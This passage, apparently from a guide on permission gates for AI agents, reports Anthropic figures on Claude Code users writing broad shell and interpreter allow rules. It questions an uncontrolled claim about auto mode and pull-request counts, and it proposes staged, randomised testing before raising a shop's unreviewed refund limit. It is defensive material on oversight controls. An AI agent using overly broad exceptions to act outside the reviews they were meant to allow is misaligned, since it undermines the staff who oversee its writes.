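People often deal with annoying prompts by writing an exception, and exceptions tend to be broad. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written shell allow rules by June 2026, and that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly as much. Almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one if those are shares of all active users, or about half did if they are shares of the rule-writers.

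The order desk could prevent such broad rules by requiring every exception to name one tool, a limit and an expiry date. A monthly report should count the writes each exception let through unchecked, so someone notices if a rule meant for refunds on one faulty lamp is being applied to half of all refunds.

A looser gate may let the agent get more done, but the benefit is hard to measure. Anthropic says that among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). The comparison was not controlled. Heavy users of Claude Code may be more likely to turn on auto mode, and they would probably produce more pull requests anyway. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of their quality.

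The shop can get a better answer by loosening the gate in stages and assigning the change at random. For example, it might want to raise the limit for unreviewed refunds from £50 to £75.

1. It replays the saved test cases under the new limit and lists every write whose verdict changes. A total can hide these changes. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, most runs that moved from a simple review to the structured format with valid output gained some permitted requests and lost others.
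2. It applies the new limit to a random tenth of customers for a month, and staff check all the newly allowed refunds afterwards.
3. It compares bad refunds, waiting times and staff hours with those for the other customers.
4. If losses stay within an amount the shop set in advance, it extends the limit to half the customers and then to all. If they don't, it restores the £50 limit.
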